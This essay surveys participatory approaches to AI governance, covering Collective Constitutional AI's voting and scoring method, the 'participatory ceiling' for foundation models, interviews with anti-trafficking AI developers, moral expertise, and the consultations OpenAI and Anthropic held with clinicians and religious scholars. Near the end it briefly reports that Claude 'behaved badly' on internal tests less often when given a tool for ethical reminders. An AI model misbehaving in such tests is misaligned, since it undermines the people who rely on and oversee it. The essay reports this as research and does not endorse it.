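A French poster from May 1968 conjugated "to participate" but replaced the last form, "they participate", with "they profit". Critics of participatory AI similarly worry that some people will participate while others profit, which they call "participation-washing".

Much of the work is unpaid. Sloane and colleagues point out that people label data when they classify photographs to prove to a website that they are human, and that Google Maps users unknowingly supply data for traffic predictions. They want companies to ask for consent, offer an alternative and pay those who agree. Payment compensates people for their work but gives them no influence. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that would record how organisers recruited participants, what the participants consented to, how much they earned and which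 decisions they affected. Participants could then check a company's claim to have listened, though someone would still need the authority to act if the claim was false.

Consultations also tend to be short. In Delgado and colleagues' review, 57 of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values did so only once. One researcher told them, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that two hours was better than nothing. That is a reasonable point, because most people don't want to spend months helping to design software. But a single meeting can record the wrong answer. Another researcher, who was building a system to allocate resources, found that participants first thought about access in their own area. As they compared cases, they began to consider poverty and other people's needs, and many ended with very different priorities. Sloane and colleagues accept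 short consultations where nothing longer is feasible, as long as organisers design them for the particular setting.

The most serious complaint is that organisers fix the goal before they consult anyone else. Birhane and colleagues discuss exercises that give each participant a defined task in documenting a dataset. Better documentation can make a system more accurate, but it does not stop someone from using an accurate system to target refugees. *The urban right to AI* (2026) says that people tend to experience participation as tokenistic when it starts after the goals and data are fixed, and proposes giving them enforceable rights instead of optional invitations.

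Delgado and colleagues reply that participants don't need to own every project. A blind person who tests whether an app works with a screen reader contributes useful knowledge and may not want to run the company. This seems right, as long as the developers don't later present the test as her approval of the whole app.

### A model with no particular users

It is fairly clear whom to ask about a tool for one hospital, but much less clear for a general-purpose language model, which may help one person with homework and another with a divorce. Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, call this limit the "participatory ceiling". They attribute it to the companies that own the models having little incentive to share control, and to a model meant for everyone having no particular community that could shape it. A teacher can say a lot about the risks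 of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but she has less to go on if a company asks her whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions".

They propose adding participation closer to where people use the model. In one of their hypothetical cases, a general model helps doctors write up conversations with patients. Patient organisations could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to adapt the model for medicine, and test it for known biases. Each clinic and its patients could then decide whether they wanted the tool. The clinics would not have to repeat the expensive work, and patients would be discussing something they understood.

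This is a good plan for tools that a clinic or school chooses. It helps less when someone uses a chatbot at home, because no institution is there to adjust the company's default settings, and someone still has to choose those defaults.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked the public about the principles a model should follow. The experiment builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible answers using written principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Further training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The list of principles is called a constitution, and Anthropic's staff had written or selected the existing one.

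The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company did not track it. They also excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants submitted 1,127 more. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered unsuitable, 275 remained. Participants cast 38,252 votes.

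Software then sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and 95% of A but only 50% of B agree with a statement. About 80% of all voters support it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so only the second statement would have qualified.

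*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, because a large group cannot outvote a smaller one. But it protects only groups the software detects from voting patterns. If wheelchair users made up 5% of each group and all rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the score would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and the statement would pass easily. The method also drops the questions people disagree on most. Suresh and colleagues note that one of these was whether a model should put individual or collective good first. If a constitution omits this question, the answer depends on the model and the rest of its training.

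About half of the public's ideas were also in Anthropic's constitution. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the standard one) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who talked to both found them about equally helpful. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

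That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the public knew more about bias than Anthropic's staff. The public's constitution was also less repetitive and more often phrased as what to do than what to avoid, and either difference might have affected the training. A fairer test would use the staff's principles rewritten in the same style. The researchers also couldn't directly measure how closely a model followed its constitution. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) reported that nobody had yet investigated whether such models followed particular principles.

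The model trained on Americans' principles gave answers that resembled Americans' political opinions slightly less, by two or three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. People who had asked for impartiality might want this, because they were saying how a chatbot should behave rather than asking it to copy their views.

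The experiment produced some evidence of better results and used a reasonably fair voting method. But it gave participants little power, since the researchers chose the voters, the scoring rule and the cut-off, and Anthropic could decide what to do with the result. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### How a good suggestion gets lost

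Even developers who want to use other people's knowledge often fail to. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems for fighting human trafficking. They included developers, researchers, law enforcement officers and staff of charities and companies. Almost everyone in this field wants to stop exploitation, so indifference does not easily explain why their systems treat people so differently. Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe four points at which a concern can disappear:

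1. **Nobody notices it.** One interviewee looked for suspicious patterns in visa categories, travel histories and addresses. Asked whether this could lead to profiling by nationality, the interviewee had nothing to add.
2. **Something else outweighs it.** An investigator of the dark web thought that the right to privacy gave way when people were being exploited.
3. **Nobody can act on it.** A researcher on a fellowship wanted to spend time with the future users of a tool for detecting forced labour, but had no money, contacts or mandate to do so, and eventually lost motivation.
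4. **It does not last.** Some tools fell out of use when the staff responsible for them left.

Other concerns did change the design of a chatbot for people who might be exploited. Its makers assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so they required no account, added a quick-exit button, and made conversations reset after two hours of inactivity.

A team was building a tool to help workers report exploitation, and frontline staff wanted it to store photographs so that they could tell apart workers with similar names. The developers refused because they thought the photographs could put workers in danger. This case is harder to classify because the developers may well have been right, even though they overruled the practitioners they had consulted. Consulting more people had not settled whose judgement should prevail, and the study does not report what the workers wanted.

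Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that people were better able to act on a concern if they had time and money, experience of more than one profession or regular contact with those affected, and a position that allowed them to refuse. One researcher, for example, could withhold victims' records from the police because the researcher's unit existed to protect victims. The interviews make this explanation plausible but cannot test it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on people's accounts of their own work, did not watch any system being built, and interviewed no survivors of trafficking.

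### Can anyone be an expert on right and wrong?

The anti-trafficking teams disagreed partly about how much privacy is worth. A person can know more than others about what happens when the police link two databases, but it is less obvious that anyone can have more expertise on whether the police should link them.

In the 1972 paper "Moral Experts", the philosopher Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers understand moral concepts, are trained to notice bad arguments, and can spend their working days thinking about moral questions. He concluded that they should reach sound answers more often than people who lack these advantages.

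One difficulty is that no event will show whether a philosopher was right about euthanasia, whereas anyone can see whether an astronomer predicted an eclipse correctly. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that this makes it hard to identify moral experts even if there are moral facts for them to know. A novice who picks the philosopher whose conclusions seem most sensible is relying on the same moral views she wanted help with.

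Some evidence also suggests that philosophical training does not remove ordinary errors. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented moral dilemmas in different orders to philosophers and other people. The order should not matter, but it influenced philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's, even among specialists in ethics. This undermines the idea that philosophers' first reactions are especially reliable, though their considered arguments may still be better than other people's.

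Moral questions also usually have parts that people can be experts on in the ordinary sense. Suppose a dying man asks a chatbot how long he has to live. A palliative care doctor knows how patients tend to react to a blunt answer, and a philosopher can explain how staying silent differs from lying. A rabbi knows what Jewish law says about such cases, and the man himself knows whether he wants the truth. All of them would improve the chatbot's answer, but none has a credential that settles how much honesty should count against comfort.

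The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Huang and colleagues cite, suggests that developers can get round the problem by looking for principles that people widely accept as fair, instead of trying to program in "the true moral theory". A company would then need fewer moral experts and more people who know how to run a fair process. But this reduces the need for moral judgement without eliminating it, because most people can agree on something unjust, and the claim that a fair process gives a principle authority is itself a moral claim.

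In *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, Sibarium (2026) complains that several senior people at Anthropic, including one who helped draft Claude's current constitution, do not believe in objective morality. Readers can reasonably want to know this about people with so much influence, but it is not a strong reason to think they would write bad principles. Someone who doubts that morality is objective can still care a great deal about honesty, and two people who are certain it is objective may disagree about everything else.

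### Whom the companies asked

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements involved politics, sexual content, or criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

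The 80% agreement is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds. The model that did the ranking had already been trained on human preference data, so its rankings might have matched people's fairly often whatever the Spec said. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec.

Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The public's comments therefore changed the document, but the company made every decision about it. One of the reviewers' reasons for postponing or rejecting proposals was that participants had judged single answers without considering wider risks, such as large-scale political manipulation. That was a sensible reason to hesitate, but OpenAI did not tell the participants about those risks and ask again, or check the final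 proposals with them.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians had helped improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress by writing ideal answers and rating the chatbot's own. They judged that a new version of GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o, depending on the type of problem. Although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, their ratings are good evidence of improvement, because clinicians know a lot about what helps a suicidal person. The ratings don't establish when a chatbot should override someone's request for privacy.

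Anthropic relied more on philosophers and religious scholars. Amanda Askell, the main author of Claude's constitution, has a doctorate in philosophy. She told Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, that companies should at least teach models to be good as we teach people to be good. Anthropic announced the current version of the constitution in January in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). The document itself, *Claude's Constitution*, credits contributors inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models.

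Anthropic met about 15 religious thinkers in late March and a group that included Jews, Hindus, Sikhs and Mormons in late April. *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics* (Ramesh, 2026) reported another consultation in October. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who attended one of the March meetings, said in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* that the company seemed sincere, but that people in the room were unsure what to do with what they had heard. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thought it might be more useful to judge such companies by their actions and business incentives than by their sincerity.

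Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes an experiment that came after scholars of neuroscience and character formation talked about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before an important action, and behaved badly much less often on several internal tests. The researchers do not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool. They could find out by giving some copies of the model a tool that returns a blank message.

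If the effect holds up, the scholars contributed real knowledge, and Anthropic might not have thought of the experiment without them. But they suggested a better way to make Claude keep to its values, which is different from deciding what those values should be. The constitution reserves that decision for the company by making Anthropic's own "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority, as Lawfare points out.

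Outsiders can still raise questions that Anthropic did not ask. The Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude Forgetting Us* criticizes Anthropic for planning Claude's moral education in detail without a comparable plan for Claude's users, who may lose the habit of judging for themselves. It asks Anthropic which abilities Claude must preserve in its users. Answering would mean adding a goal, which only Anthropic can decide to do.
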